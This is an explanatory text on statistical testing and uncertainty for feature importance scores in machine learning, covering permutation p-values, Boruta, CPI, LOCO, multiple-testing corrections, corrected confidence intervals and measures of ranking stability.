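A worthless feature can get a positive score by luck, whether an analyst shuffles, redraws or removes it. Ranking the scores doesn't solve this. In *ShadowVIMP*, Müller, Hornung and colleagues (2026) describe an Alzheimer's study that kept the 15 highest-ranking biomarkers, a rule that would select 15 even if none were related to the disease.

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, such as "this feature is unrelated to the target". The p-value is the probability of getting an importance score at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. A false positive is a small p-value for a feature whose null hypothesis is true. A test's power is the probability that it gives a small p-value when the null hypothesis is false.

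### The p-value of a permutation test

A permutation test compares the real score with scores from shuffled data. If $B$ is the number of shuffles and $b$ the number that give a score at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + b}{1 + B}.$$

If 4 of 99 shuffles score at least as high as the real data, $p$ is (4 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.05. Under the null hypothesis, the real data is equivalent to one more shuffle, so its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking and has a 5% chance of landing in the top five.

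Many programs report $b/B$ instead, but *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that this value is too small. With 20 shuffles and a cutoff of 0.05, using $b/B$ gives false positives 9.5% of the time. The error matters most when there are many tests. If an analyst tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each and no gene has any effect, about 30 genes will get a p-value of exactly zero, and no later correction can make them insignificant. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula with the added ones is exact if the shuffles all differ from one another and from the original order. If shuffles can repeat, as in most software, the formula gives a slightly larger p-value than necessary, which is safe.

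### Rows that depend on one another

The test requires exchangeable rows, meaning that under the null hypothesis every reordering of the shuffled column is equally likely. Independent rows from one population meet this condition, but repeated measurements usually don't.

Suppose a table has ten rows for each of 50 patients, and both the target and a useless feature stay constant within each patient. The correlation between the two varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.14, because there are only 50 independent observations. Shuffling the 500 rows individually produces correlations with a standard deviation of only 0.045. A two-sided test at the 5% level then gives a false positive more than half the time.

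The analyst should instead shuffle the feature's values between patients, so that all ten rows of one patient receive another patient's value. If the feature changes within patients, as a daily dose does, the analyst can shuffle it within each patient, provided the order of a patient's rows doesn't matter.

In a time series the order matters, because neighboring values resemble each other. The analyst can cut the series into long blocks and shuffle the blocks, or shift the whole column by a random number of steps and move the values that fall off the end to the beginning. Both methods keep most of the dependence between neighbors, but their p-values are approximate. Neither works if the series has a trend, because early and late values are then not interchangeable.

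### What each kind of shuffle tests

Strobl and colleagues point out that a permutation test is valid only if its shuffles leave the distribution of the data unchanged under the null hypothesis. Shuffling different columns therefore tests different hypotheses.

| What the analyst does | Null hypothesis for which the p-value is valid |
|---|---|
| Shuffles the target and retrains | The target is unrelated to all the features |
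| Shuffles one feature and retrains | The feature is independent of everything else in the table, including the target |
| Shuffles one feature in held-out rows and keeps the model | The feature is independent of everything else in the table, including the target |
| Redraws one feature given the others and keeps the model | The feature has no conditional association with the target |

Altmann and colleagues introduced PIMP, a test based on shuffling the target, in *Permutation importance* (2010). The analyst shuffles the target, trains a new model, scores every feature, and repeats, then compares each feature's real score with its scores from the shuffled data. Each shuffle requires only one new model for all the features and keeps the relations between features intact. To save time, the analyst can fit a normal curve to about 50 of a feature's shuffled-data scores and read the p-value from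 the curve.

PIMP can also correct biased importance measures. A feature with many categories gets a high impurity-based score even when the target is shuffled, so its real score must be higher to count as significant. *Exploratory integration of near-infrared spectroscopy with clinical data* uses PIMP with impurity scores to select features for detecting hepatitis C.

However, PIMP's null hypothesis is that no feature is related to the target. If even one is, the p-values of the other features are no longer guaranteed to be valid, and a useless feature can look significant because it is correlated with a useful one. *Detection of independent associations in a large epidemiologic dataset* shuffled the outcome 999 times to test for "absence of association between a given covariate and the outcome", but the shuffle guarantees valid p-values only if no covariate is associated with the outcome.

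To test a single feature, Hapfelmeier and Ulm shuffle only that feature, grow a new forest, and record the importance of the shuffled column. Mentch and Hooker also retrain on a shuffled feature. Testing 20 features with 99 shuffles each takes 1,980 new models, compared with 99 for PIMP. *Conditional independence testing* (2019) compares the models' test errors instead and presents the result as a test of conditional association. But shuffling also breaks the feature's links with the other features, so the test can find a useless feature significant because the learner used it in place of a useful one. The published algorithm also divides by $B$ without adding one to the numerator and denominator, so it can return a p-value of zero.

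Repeated shuffles with a fixed model take much less computation, but the spread of their scores reflects only the randomness of shuffling. Going from 10 shuffles to 1,000 makes the standard error of the average ten times smaller without adding any data. An analyst who treats this standard error as the uncertainty of the score will find almost any positive score significant with enough shuffles.

The same shuffles do give a valid p-value if the analyst counts how often the shuffled loss on held-out rows is no larger than the real loss. But a small p-value shows only that the feature depends on the target or the other features, not necessarily on the target. Ewald and colleagues use the model $x_1 - x_2$ as a counterexample. Its two features are identical and unrelated to the target, yet with enough rows nearly every shuffle of $x_1$ raises the loss, so the p-value is about as small as the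 number of shuffles allows.

### Shadow features

Boruta, a selection method named after a Slavic forest god, compares real features with shuffled copies of them, called shadow features, within the same forest:

1. Copy every feature and shuffle each copy separately.
2. Train a random forest on the originals and the copies together, and compute all their permutation scores.
3. Give a hit to every original feature that scores higher than the best copy.
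4. Repeat with new shuffles. After each run, use a binomial test to check whether a feature has hits in significantly more or fewer than half of the runs. Keep it in the first case and discard it in the second.

A feature with an even chance of a hit in each run would get ten hits in ten runs with a probability of 1 in 1,024. A useless feature has much less than an even chance of beating the best of many copies in a single run. If it behaved just like 100 copies, its chance would be about 1%. This makes Boruta cautious, but it repeats the binomial test after every run without correcting for the repetition, so Müller and colleagues consider it a heuristic rather than a rigorous test. The runs also share the same rows, so a useless feature that happens to match the target in those rows can get a hit every time.

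Shuffling each copy separately also removes the correlation between copies, even though correlation can inflate the scaled scores that Boruta uses, including those of useless features. Müller and colleagues' method, shadowVIMP, shuffles whole rows of copies so that the copies stay correlated. It then compares each feature with its own copy instead of the highest-scoring copy, so a copy with many categories doesn't raise the threshold for every other feature.

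Degenhardt, Seifert and Szymczak (2017), in *Evaluation of variable selection methods for random forests and omics data sets*, compared several methods on simulated data with 100 rows and 5,000 features. When no feature was related to the target, Boruta typically selected four or five features, while a method called Vita typically selected none. Vita mirrors the zero and negative scores around zero and uses the result as the distribution of chance scores, so it needs a table with many useless features.

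The test retrained the model on 500 shuffles of the target and selected every feature whose real score was higher than all 500 of its shuffled scores. It made a median of ten false selections, which is what chance predicts. A useless feature has a 1/501 chance of being selected, so 5,000 such features would produce about ten false selections.

In a simulation by Degenhardt and colleagues with 150 relevant features in correlated groups, Boruta found 79% of them and Vita 62%. Recursive feature elimination, which looks for a small set that predicts well, found 7%. Each relevant feature was a noisy version of one of the three hidden quantities that determined the target, so the results show how well the methods find everything related to the target, not how well they find features that add information to the rest. On real breast cancer data, shuffling the target took more than 70 hours, compared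 with about two hours for Boruta and less than six minutes for Vita.

### Tests on row-by-row losses

Another group of tests compares two losses for each held-out row and needs no repeated training. The conditional predictive impact (CPI), proposed by Watson and Wright (2019), in *Testing Conditional Independence in Supervised Learning Algorithms*, is a test of conditional importance. The analyst replaces the feature with its knockoff and computes how much the loss of each row rises:

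$$\Delta_i = \ell(y_i, f(\tilde x_i)) - \ell(y_i, f(x_i))$$

Here $\tilde x_i$ is row $i$ with the knockoff in place of the real value. The test statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error,

$$t = \frac{\bar\Delta}{s/\sqrt{n}},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences over $n$ rows. The analyst compares it with a t-distribution and looks only for positive values, since an important feature should lower the loss.

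For small samples, Watson and Wright use a permutation test. If the feature has no conditional association and the knockoff is valid, swapping the two changes nothing, so each row's difference is equally likely to be positive or negative. With ten rows, there are $2^{10}$, or 1,024, ways to assign the signs. The p-value is the share of these assignments whose average difference is at least as large as the observed one.

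Watson and Wright tested CPI on 10,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 rows, with ten correlated features whose coefficients ranged from 0 to 0.9. CPI kept false positives at the intended 5% with linear models, random forests, neural networks and support vector machines. It also had high power, except when a linear model was fitted to a nonlinear relation. Both the features and the knockoffs were normally distributed, which favored the method. Watson and Wright warn that with poor knockoffs, CPI can produce more false positives than intended. For tables that mix numbers and categories, *Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data* (2022) likewise identifies sampling valid knockoffs as the main difficulty.

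*Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* describes a similar comparison for LOCO, which tests whether the mean or median of the row-by-row differences in loss is positive. For the median, the analyst can use a sign test, which only counts how many differences are positive, or a Wilcoxon test, which also ranks them by size. The Wilcoxon test is usually more powerful but assumes that the differences are spread symmetrically around their median.

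Lei and colleagues tried the test on 200 rows with 500 features, five of which had an effect. A lasso trained on half the rows selected 17 features, including all five. The intervals computed on the other half were well above zero for those five and around zero for the 12 that had no effect.

The LOCO test applies only to the two trained models, so a small p-value means that this reduced model predicts worse than this full model, whatever the reason. In Watson and Wright's simulations, LOCO often gave fewer false positives than the intended 5%, but more than that with a neural network on nonlinear data.

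### Two tests of the same useless features

The four-feature example, in which neither $x_2$ nor $x_4$ affects the target, shows how far the two tests can disagree. Burk and colleagues ran both tests with random forests and corrected the p-values because they were testing four features.

| Feature | Effect on the target | CPI, t-test | LOCO, Wilcoxon test |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | Yes | $4 \times 10^{-160}$ | $8 \times 10^{-243}$ |
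| $x_2$ | No | 0.11 | $2 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| $x_3$ | Yes | $2 \times 10^{-161}$ | $4 \times 10^{-224}$ |
| $x_4$ | No | 0.40 | $2 \times 10^{-33}$ |

The two tests used different corrections, but this can't explain the gap. Without any correction, $x_2$ would have a p-value of about 0.08 with CPI and $5 \times 10^{-9}$ with LOCO.

The likely explanation is again the forest's default setting. When the analyst removes either useless feature, the forest draws one random candidate feature per split instead of two, and the chance that a split can use $x_1$ falls from one half to one third. Without $x_2$, a third of the splits have to use $x_4$, which is pure noise. The reduced forests are therefore less accurate, and with enough held-out rows even a small loss of accuracy gives a tiny p-value. CPI avoids this problem because it computes both losses with the same forest.

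This explanation fits the results but is unproven, because Burk and colleagues trained each forest only once and didn't vary the setting. To test it, an analyst could let every split in both forests consider all available features. If the setting is the cause, the score for $x_4$ should then fall to about zero. The analyst could also retrain with $x_4$ shuffled instead of removed.

### Why normal approximations fail at zero

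Even with a well-behaved learner, the usual test of whether a feature's population importance is zero breaks down exactly when the importance is zero. Suppose a linear regression learns a small coefficient $b$ for a useless feature $x$ that has variance 1 and is independent of the others. The noise $e$ has variance $\sigma^2$, and the other coefficients are correct. The LOCO difference for one row is

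$$\Delta = e^2 - (e - bx)^2 = 2bex - b^2x^2.$$

Its mean is $-b^2$, and the standard error of its average over $n$ test rows is about $2|b|\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. With $n$ training rows, $b$ is typically around $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so the mean is about $-\sigma^2/n$ and the standard error about $2\sigma^2/n$. Because both shrink at the same rate, their ratio doesn't approach a standard normal distribution as $n$ grows. Its average stays at about −0.4, and a one-sided test at the 5% level gives false positives only about 2.5% of the time. With other learners, the reduced model can be the worse one, as with the forests above, and false positives can become very common.

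A useful feature doesn't have this problem. Its average difference approaches a positive number while the standard error shrinks towards zero, so the normal approximation works. Reyero Lobo and colleagues describe the failure using the influence function, which measures how much a single row shifts an estimate and is zero when the importance is zero. They note that conditional importance and Shapley-based scores are affected too.

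One remedy, proposed by Williamson and colleagues, is to measure the accuracy of the full and reduced models on different rows. The losses then don't cancel row by row, and the standard error stays large enough for the normal approximation. But the test loses much of its power. Suppose the target is $0.2x$ plus noise with variance 1, both models are perfect, and there are 1,000 test rows. The importance of $x$ is 0.04. Using the same rows for both models gives a standard error of 0.013, so the importance is 3.1 standard errors above zero. With 500 separate rows for each model, the standard error is 0.091, and the importance is only 0.4 standard errors above zero.

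Another remedy is to keep the paired rows and widen the margin of error by $c/\sqrt{n}$, where $c$ is a constant. Verdinelli and Wasserman base $c$ on the spread of the target. In the example, this adds 0.032 to the usual one-sided margin of 0.021, so a score of 0.04 is no longer significant. Reyero Lobo and colleagues justify a smaller addition, such as $c/n$, by their result that the error of conditional importance shrinks faster. That adds 0.001 here, and the feature remains significant. The justification comes from linear models with normal features, so it is weaker for other data.

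They also propose a Wilcoxon or sign test on the losses before and after redrawing the feature. With an exact sampler, the false-positive rate is correct for any number of rows. With an estimated sampler, the rate exceeds the intended level by at most the total variation distance between the estimated and true distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event under the two. This distance is measured over all test rows jointly, so small errors in the sampler can add up across rows.

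In a linear simulation with 100 features, the tests with the $c/n$ correction kept false positives at the intended 5%. Splitting the rows did so only with a large sample, and it had little power. On the breast tumor data, the corrected tests found no important features. The Wilcoxon test with redrawn values found some, and it kept false positives under control for an artificial useless feature.

### Testing many features

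If an analyst tests 50 useless features at the 5% level, an average of 2.5 will look significant. The chance of at least one false positive, called the family-wise error rate, is 92% if the tests are independent. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the features the analyst declares important.

The simplest way to control the family-wise error rate is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the cutoff by the number of tests. Holm's method is never less powerful. It compares the smallest of $m$ p-values with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its cutoff. To control the false discovery rate, the Benjamini–Hochberg method finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $0.05k/m$, and classifies the $k$ features with the smallest p-values as important.

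Suppose five features have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.020, 0.035 and 0.60. Without correction, four are significant at the 5% level. Bonferroni keeps one, Holm keeps two, and Benjamini–Hochberg keeps all four.

Burk and colleagues recommend controlling the false discovery rate in exploratory work, where a few false leads are acceptable, and the family-wise error rate when avoiding false positives takes priority. The Benjamini–Yekutieli method controls the false discovery rate under any kind of dependence between tests, which Benjamini–Hochberg does not guarantee, but it is stricter and would keep only one feature in the example.

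Strict cutoffs also require many shuffles, because the smallest possible p-value with $B$ shuffles is $1/(1+B)$. With 5,000 features, Bonferroni requires p-values of at most 0.00001, which takes about 100,000 shuffles, and as many forests if each shuffle needs a new one. Müller and colleagues reduce the number of shuffles by putting the scores of all shadow features on a common scale and pooling them. Each run then adds 5,000 chance scores instead of one, but the pooled p-values are valid only if the rescaled scores follow similar distributions.

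Watson and Wright used CPI on 94 breast cancer samples to test 2,609 gene sets for a link with an aggressive subtype. They found 660 significant sets at a false discovery rate of 5%, so about 33 should be false discoveries if the method's assumptions hold. Two standard methods based on marginal association found 137 and 74. Many of CPI's top-ranked sets came from cancer research, which supports the findings. But CPI tests a stricter hypothesis and should in theory have less power when genes inside a set are correlated with genes outside it, as Watson and Wright acknowledge. Without knowing which sets matter, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from greater power and how much from imperfect knockoffs for 13,064 genes.

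## Measuring how much scores and rankings vary

A feature can pass a significance test and still swap ranks with nearby features when the analyst collects new data. A ranking of 20 features implies 190 pairwise comparisons, and testing each feature's score against zero doesn't test any of them. To find out how far to trust the scores and their order, the analyst has to repeat the analysis and change something each time, and the kind of variation this measures depends on what is changed.

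### Four sources of variation

A feature's score varies with the shuffle, the test rows, the training rows and the training seed. Measuring the variation from each source requires a different kind of repetition.

| Source | What the analyst repeats | What the repetitions miss |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle | Shuffles the column again, with the same model and test rows | Test rows, training rows, training seed |
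| Test rows | Resamples the test rows and scores the same model again | Training rows, training seed |
| Training rows | Retrains on resampled rows and scores each model on the rows left out | Training seed, if it stays fixed |
| Training seed | Retrains on the same rows with a new seed | Training rows, test rows |

The first two rows of the table are enough for an audit of one fixed model. Describing a training procedure or the world also requires the last two. In *Local MDI+*, for example, Liang, Rewolinski and colleagues (2025) retrained tree ensembles with different seeds and compared the resulting importance rankings for individual rows of data. The seed matters more for some models than for others. Paillard and colleagues found signs that neural networks are more sensitive to their random starting weights than forests are to the random choice of features at each split.

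Conditional importance has a fifth source of variation, because the analyst also trains the sampler on a finite dataset. Few confidence intervals account for this variation. Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023) left it out of theirs in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance* and called it an important problem for future work.

### Why repeated shuffles give error bars that are too narrow

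Many programs shuffle each column several times and draw an error bar from the spread of the scores. This error bar can miss much of the variation. For example, suppose $x$ is normal with variance 1, the target is $x$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts exactly $x$, and the analyst has 100 test rows. The ideal score is 2.

Scores from single shuffles have a standard deviation of about 0.22, so the average of 50 shuffles has a standard error of 0.03. But a different sample of 100 test rows would typically change that average by about 0.30, mostly because the variance of $x$ differs from sample to sample. The standard error is therefore ten times too small, even with a perfect model and no retraining.

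To include the test rows, Molnar and colleagues average the rise in loss over the shuffles for each row separately. If $L_i$ is that average for row $i$ and $\bar L$ is the mean over all $n$ rows, the variance of the score is roughly

$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(L_i - \bar L)^2.$$

This formula assumes that the replacement values are fresh draws from the feature's distribution. In an ordinary shuffle they come from the same test rows, so an extreme value affects the score both in its own row and in the row that receives it. As a result, the formula underestimates the standard error in the example, giving 0.17 after many shuffles. The analyst can avoid this underestimate by drawing whole test rows with replacement, shuffling within the new set, and repeating the calculation a few hundred times.

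### Intervals for a training procedure

Molnar and colleagues show that the importance ranking from a single model can differ from the ranking averaged over refits. They trained a random forest to predict heart disease from the records of 918 patients and computed conditional importance. Both a single forest and an average over 15 refits gave high scores to the slope of a segment of the electrocardiogram and the type of chest pain. The next highest scores went to cholesterol and the resting electrocardiogram in the single forest, but to the patient's sex and another electrocardiogram measurement taken during exercise in the average. In both analyses, only two features had intervals that excluded zero, so the data gave little support for any order among the rest.

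Their method estimates learner importance by averaging over refits:

1. Draw a random part of the rows for training and keep the others for testing.
2. Train a model and compute the feature's score on the test rows.
3. Repeat both steps until there are $m$ scores, $s_1$ to $s_m$.
4. Average the scores to get $\bar s$, and compute their variance.
5. Multiply that variance by $1/m$ plus a correction, and take the square root to get the standard error.

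In symbols, with $n_1$ training rows and $n_2$ test rows in each refit, the squared standard error is

$$\widehat{\text{Var}}(\bar s) = \left(\frac{1}{m} + \frac{n_2}{n_1}\right)\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{d=1}^{m}(s_d - \bar s)^2.$$

The 95% interval is $\bar s$ plus or minus this standard error times the 97.5% quantile of a t-distribution with $m-1$ degrees of freedom.

Without the term $n_2/n_1$, this would be the usual formula for the mean of independent measurements. The refits aren't independent, because they all draw on the same table. If each pair of scores has a correlation of $\rho$, the scores differ less from one another than they would across new datasets, and averaging them cancels less of the error. Correcting for both effects gives the factor $1/m + \rho/(1-\rho)$. Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio, who devised the correction for prediction error, set $\rho$ to the share of rows used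 for testing, which makes $\rho/(1-\rho)$ equal to $n_2/n_1$.

Suppose a table has 1,000 rows, and each refit trains on 632 of them and tests on the other 368. Over 15 refits, a feature's scores have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The factor is 1/15 + 368/632 = 0.649, so the standard error is $0.10 \times \sqrt{0.649}$, or 0.081. The quantile is 2.14, so the interval is 0.33 to 0.67. Without the correction, it would be 0.44 to 0.56, less than a third as wide.

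The uncorrected interval also keeps shrinking toward zero width as the analyst adds refits. The corrected interval stops shrinking at about ±0.15 in this example, because refitting adds no information beyond what is in the table's 1,000 rows.

### How often the intervals are right

A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of repetitions. To check this, Molnar and colleagues simulated each setting 10,000 times and counted how often the interval contained the procedure's true average score. One of their targets was $x_1 - x_2$ plus noise with variance 1, where both features were uniform between 0 and 1. The table shows the results for permutation importance with 1,000 rows and 15 refits. Subsampling draws the training rows without replacement, and the bootstrap draws them with replacement.

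| Model | Subsampling, uncorrected | Subsampling, corrected | Bootstrap, uncorrected | Bootstrap, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 21% | 60% | 25% | 68% |
| Random forest | 38% | 86% | 42% | 90% |
| Decision tree | 34% | 81% | 42% | 90% |

When every refit used new data, the ordinary formula reached 95% coverage for all three models, so the failure comes from refits sharing rows. Across all settings, coverage ranged from 21% to 68% without the correction and from 59% to 99% with it. The correction is worth using, but for a linear regression, a "95%" interval is better read as closer to a 60% or 70% one.

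The correction is rough because it assumes that the correlation between refits depends only on how many rows they share, not on which ones. Molnar and colleagues say this assumption is usually wrong, and *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025), which uses the same correction, gives the same caveat. For prediction error, a method based on repeated nested cross-validation is more accurate, but it can take up to 1,000 times as much computation.

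Extra refits make coverage worse, because the factor $1/m$ keeps falling while the information in the data stays the same, but fewer than about ten refits give very wide intervals. Molnar and colleagues recommend about 15 refits and consider 10 to 20 acceptable. They prefer the bootstrap for cautious intervals, but it repeats rows. If the procedure tunes its settings by splitting the training data again, copies of the same row can end up on both sides of the split.

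Burk and colleagues report a later recommendation to use 25 subsamples for the corrected method, with 90% of the rows used for training. It comes from *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error* (Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues, 2024), which compared 13 kinds of interval on 19 prediction problems. These settings lower the factor from 0.649 to 1/25 + 1/9 = 0.151, but make each score noisier because it rests on fewer test rows. If test rows caused all the variation in the example above, the standard deviation would rise from 0.10 to about 0.19 and the interval would narrow from ±0.17 to ±0.15.

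A better reason to train on 90% of the rows is that the models then resemble the final one, which the analyst will train on every row. But the comparison covered only intervals for prediction error, and nobody has shown that the same settings are best for importance scores.

### What a narrow interval describes

Burk and colleagues computed corrected intervals for the boosted trees in the four-feature example, using ten subsamples. The scores are again drops in R², and $x_2$ is the useless feature correlated with $x_1$.

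| Feature | Score | Corrected 95% interval | Ideal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1.62 | 1.56 to 1.69 | 1.59 |
| $x_2$ | 0.0011 | 0.0005 to 0.0017 | 0 |
| $x_3$ | 0.38 | 0.36 to 0.40 | 0.40 |

The intervals for the two useful features contain the ideal scores, but the one for $x_2$ excludes zero. This may be correct, because the interval estimates how much boosted trees rely on $x_2$ when they are trained on samples of this size, and they do appear to rely on it slightly, as a stand-in for $x_1$. That reliance doesn't show that $x_2$ adds any information about the target beyond what $x_1$ provides. When Burk and colleagues tested for such added information with knockoffs and a random forest, $x_2$ was not significant.

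Bias creates the same gap for useful features. A lasso shrinks coefficients by design, and if it shrinks one by 10% in every refit, the feature's average score will be about 10% below the ideal. With enough data, the interval will narrow around the wrong value. Molnar and colleagues prove that conditional importance under squared error has no such bias if the procedure's predictions are right on average. That condition is hard to check, and they name model choice, regularization and feature selection as common ways to violate it.

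### Comparing two rankings

An analyst who cares about the order more than the scores can compare rankings from different refits. Spearman's correlation uses the difference $d_j$ between a feature's two ranks. With $p$ features and no ties, it is

$$r_S = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{p(p^2-1)}.$$

Kendall's correlation is the share of feature pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Like Spearman's, it is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. If two rankings of five features differ only in the order of the first two, Spearman's correlation is 0.9. Kendall's is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, because nine of the ten pairs are in the same order and one is reversed.

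Swapping the last two features would give the same values, although analysts rarely care about that end of the list. In a table with many useless features, their arbitrary order can dominate the result. If the top five of 20 features keep the same ranks in every refit and the other 15 come out in random order, Spearman's correlation averages only 0.58 and Kendall's 0.45. The correlation can also be high when the top features change order. If the bottom 15 never move but the top five are reversed, Spearman's correlation is 0.97, even though the leading feature has dropped to fifth place.

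Overlap is a better measure for a short list of top features. The Jaccard index divides the number of features in both lists by the number in at least one. Two top-five lists that share three features contain seven different features in total, so the index is 3/7, or 0.43.

Part of any overlap is luck. Two random lists of five from 20 features share 5 × 5/20 = 1.25 features on average. The Kuncheva index subtracts this from both the actual and the largest possible overlap. With $k$ features in each list and $r$ shared, it is

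$$\frac{r - k^2/p}{k - k^2/p} = \frac{3 - 1.25}{5 - 1.25} = 0.47.$$

The correction matters more for long lists. Two random top-15 lists drawn from 20 features typically share about 11 features, so their Jaccard index is around 0.6 by chance alone, while the Kuncheva index averages zero.

Nogueira and colleagues extended this idea to any number of lists, which may also differ in length. Let $\hat p_j$ be the share of the $M$ lists that contain feature $j$, and let $\bar k$ be the average length of a list. Their index is

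$$1 - \frac{\frac{1}{p}\sum_j \frac{M}{M-1}\,\hat p_j(1-\hat p_j)}{\frac{\bar k}{p}\left(1 - \frac{\bar k}{p}\right)}.$$

The numerator is the average variance of a feature's presence in the lists, and the denominator is what that variance would be if the lists were random. In the example, four of the 20 features appear in exactly one of the two lists, and each contributes a variance of 0.5. The numerator is therefore 2/20 = 0.1, the denominator is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, and the index is again 1 − 0.1/0.1875 = 0.47.

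None of these indices accounts for features that can substitute for each other. If one refit picks a gene and the next picks a near-copy of it, the index counts a disagreement, although both lists contain nearly the same information. Comparing groups of correlated features instead of individual features is a fairer measure of stability.

### Certifying an order

A stability index summarizes how much the rankings agree, but it doesn't show which positions are reliable. To check the order of two features, an interval for the difference between their scores is better than a separate interval for each. Suppose two features average 0.50 and 0.42 over the 15 refits in the earlier example, each with a standard deviation of 0.10. Their separate intervals, 0.33 to 0.67 and 0.25 to 0.59, overlap heavily. But an unusual set of test rows may raise or lower both scores together, so the difference between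 them could have a standard deviation of only 0.03. The corrected interval for the difference is then 0.03 to 0.13, which is entirely above zero and so supports the order.

This works for two features chosen in advance. If an analyst instead tests the top feature after seeing the ranking, luck probably contributed to that feature's score, and among 190 pairs some differences will look large by chance. *Top-k Feature Importance Ranking* (Chen, Tang and Allen, 2025) describes two methods that address this problem. Jeremy Goldwasser and Giles Hooker test pairs of features in sequence to determine whether the top $k$ places are statistically significant. Yoav Benjamini and Bitya Neuhof give every feature a confidence interval for its rank, and the intervals hold for all features simultaneously.

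Pairwise tests that account for the number of pairs can produce rank intervals of this kind. Among six features, if one scores significantly higher than a given feature and three score significantly lower, the given feature's rank must be 2 or 3. If a feature doesn't differ significantly from any other, its interval is 1 to 6. This wide interval is useful because a plain ranked list would give the feature a single place despite the uncertainty.

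Chen and colleagues object that the sequential tests assume normally distributed, independent scores, which correlated features violate. They also consider it wasteful to estimate the importance of every feature when a laboratory can afford to follow up only a few dozen candidates out of hundreds of genetic variants. Their own method, RAMPART, concentrates the computation on the leading features:

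1. Draw a small random set of rows and a small random set of features, together called a minipatch. Train a model on it and rank the features it contains.
2. Repeat this for many minipatches, and average each feature's rank over those in which it appeared.
3. Discard the lower half of the features.
4. Repeat the process with the remaining features until the list is close to the desired length $k$.

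With 1,000 features and $k = 10$, this takes six rounds, and the last one ranks about 31 features. Chen and colleagues prove that the method finds the correct top $k$ in the correct order with high probability. The proof assumes, among other things, that a more important feature outranks a less important one in more than half of the minipatches that contain both. The number of minipatches required for the guarantee grows as $M^3/m$, where $M$ is the number of features and $m$ is the number in each minipatch. For 1,000 features and minipatches of 100, that is ten million before multiplying by any constants, so the theorem is of little use for choosing how many to run in practice.

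The "correct" order also depends on the chosen model and importance measure, and when features are correlated, minipatches change it further. In the example, about 90% of the minipatches that include a feature leave out its near-copy, and in those minipatches the feature gets credit for everything the two share. This keeps correlated features from diluting one another's scores, but it moves the ranking from conditional towards marginal association.

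### Separable scores from one fixed model

Another approach is to run the importance method many times and check how far down the ranking the features' scores stay separate. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) did this for local explanations such as SHAP in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*. They ran each method 50 times on the same prediction and estimated the distribution of each feature's scores. The distance between two features is 1 minus the ratio of the area their distributions share to the total area they cover. A ranking is $k$-stable if every pair of its top $k$ features is further apart than a chosen threshold.

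The measure shows little beyond whether the analyst has used enough random samples. For normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means that differ by $\Delta$, the distance is $(2\Phi(z)-1)/\Phi(z)$, where $z = \Delta/(2\sigma)$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two permutation scores differ by 0.1 and vary between shuffles with a standard deviation of 0.05, the distance is 0.81. If every run averages 25 shuffles, the standard deviation falls to 0.01 and the distance is practically 1. The ranking now looks fully reliable, although the data and model are unchanged. On two of the four datasets that Conti and colleagues used, SHAP reached a distance of 1 throughout because its scores were nearly identical in every run.

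### Stability selection

An analyst who needs a set of features rather than a ranking can use stability selection, which Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann introduced in 2010. The analyst draws many random halves of the data, selects features on each half, and keeps those selected in at least a fraction $\pi$ of the halves. Any selection rule can be used, such as taking the ten features with the highest importance scores.

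The method's appeal is a bound on mistakes. If a selection contains $q$ of the $p$ features on average and $\pi$ is above one half, the expected number of useless features in the final set is at most

$$\frac{q^2}{(2\pi - 1)\,p}.$$

With 1,000 features, ten selected each time and a threshold of 90%, the bound is 100/(0.8 × 1,000), or 0.125 false selections. With 20 features and five selected each time, it is 25/(0.8 × 20), or about 1.6. That is too weak to be much use when the final set has perhaps four or five features. The bound is most helpful when there are many candidate features and only a few are selected each time.

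The bound assumes that the selection rule does no worse than random guessing and that every useless feature is equally likely to be selected. Correlation breaks the second assumption. A useless feature that closely tracks a useful one will enter the top ten much more often than other useless features, and it may do so in nearly every half of the data. Correlation can also make useful features appear less often. If two nearly identical useful features alternate in the top ten, each appears in about half of the selections and neither reaches 90%.

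### Averaging models before scoring them

The most direct way to make scores more stable is to use more data. When that isn't possible, the analyst can score a combined model, as Paillard and colleagues recommend. They tested this against averaging the separate models' scores, using three standard simulated problems, each with 20 features and as much noise as signal. They trained neural networks and decision trees, varied either the training rows or the seed, and repeated each experiment 100 times. They treated estimates from 100,000 rows as the true scores.

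For LOCO and SAGE, scoring the combined model gave smaller errors and separated useful from useless features better. Rankings from different cross-validation folds also had higher Spearman correlations. For LOCO under squared error, Paillard and colleagues derive the size of the gain. If $B$ models make predictions with a pairwise correlation of $\rho$, then apart from chance error in the test rows, the error of the combined model's score is

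$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{B}$$

times the error of the averaged scores. Ten models with a correlation of 0.5 reduce the error to 55%, and no number of such models can reduce it below 50%. It therefore pays to make the models differ. In the experiments, the gain was larger when each model had its own resampled training rows than when only the seed changed.

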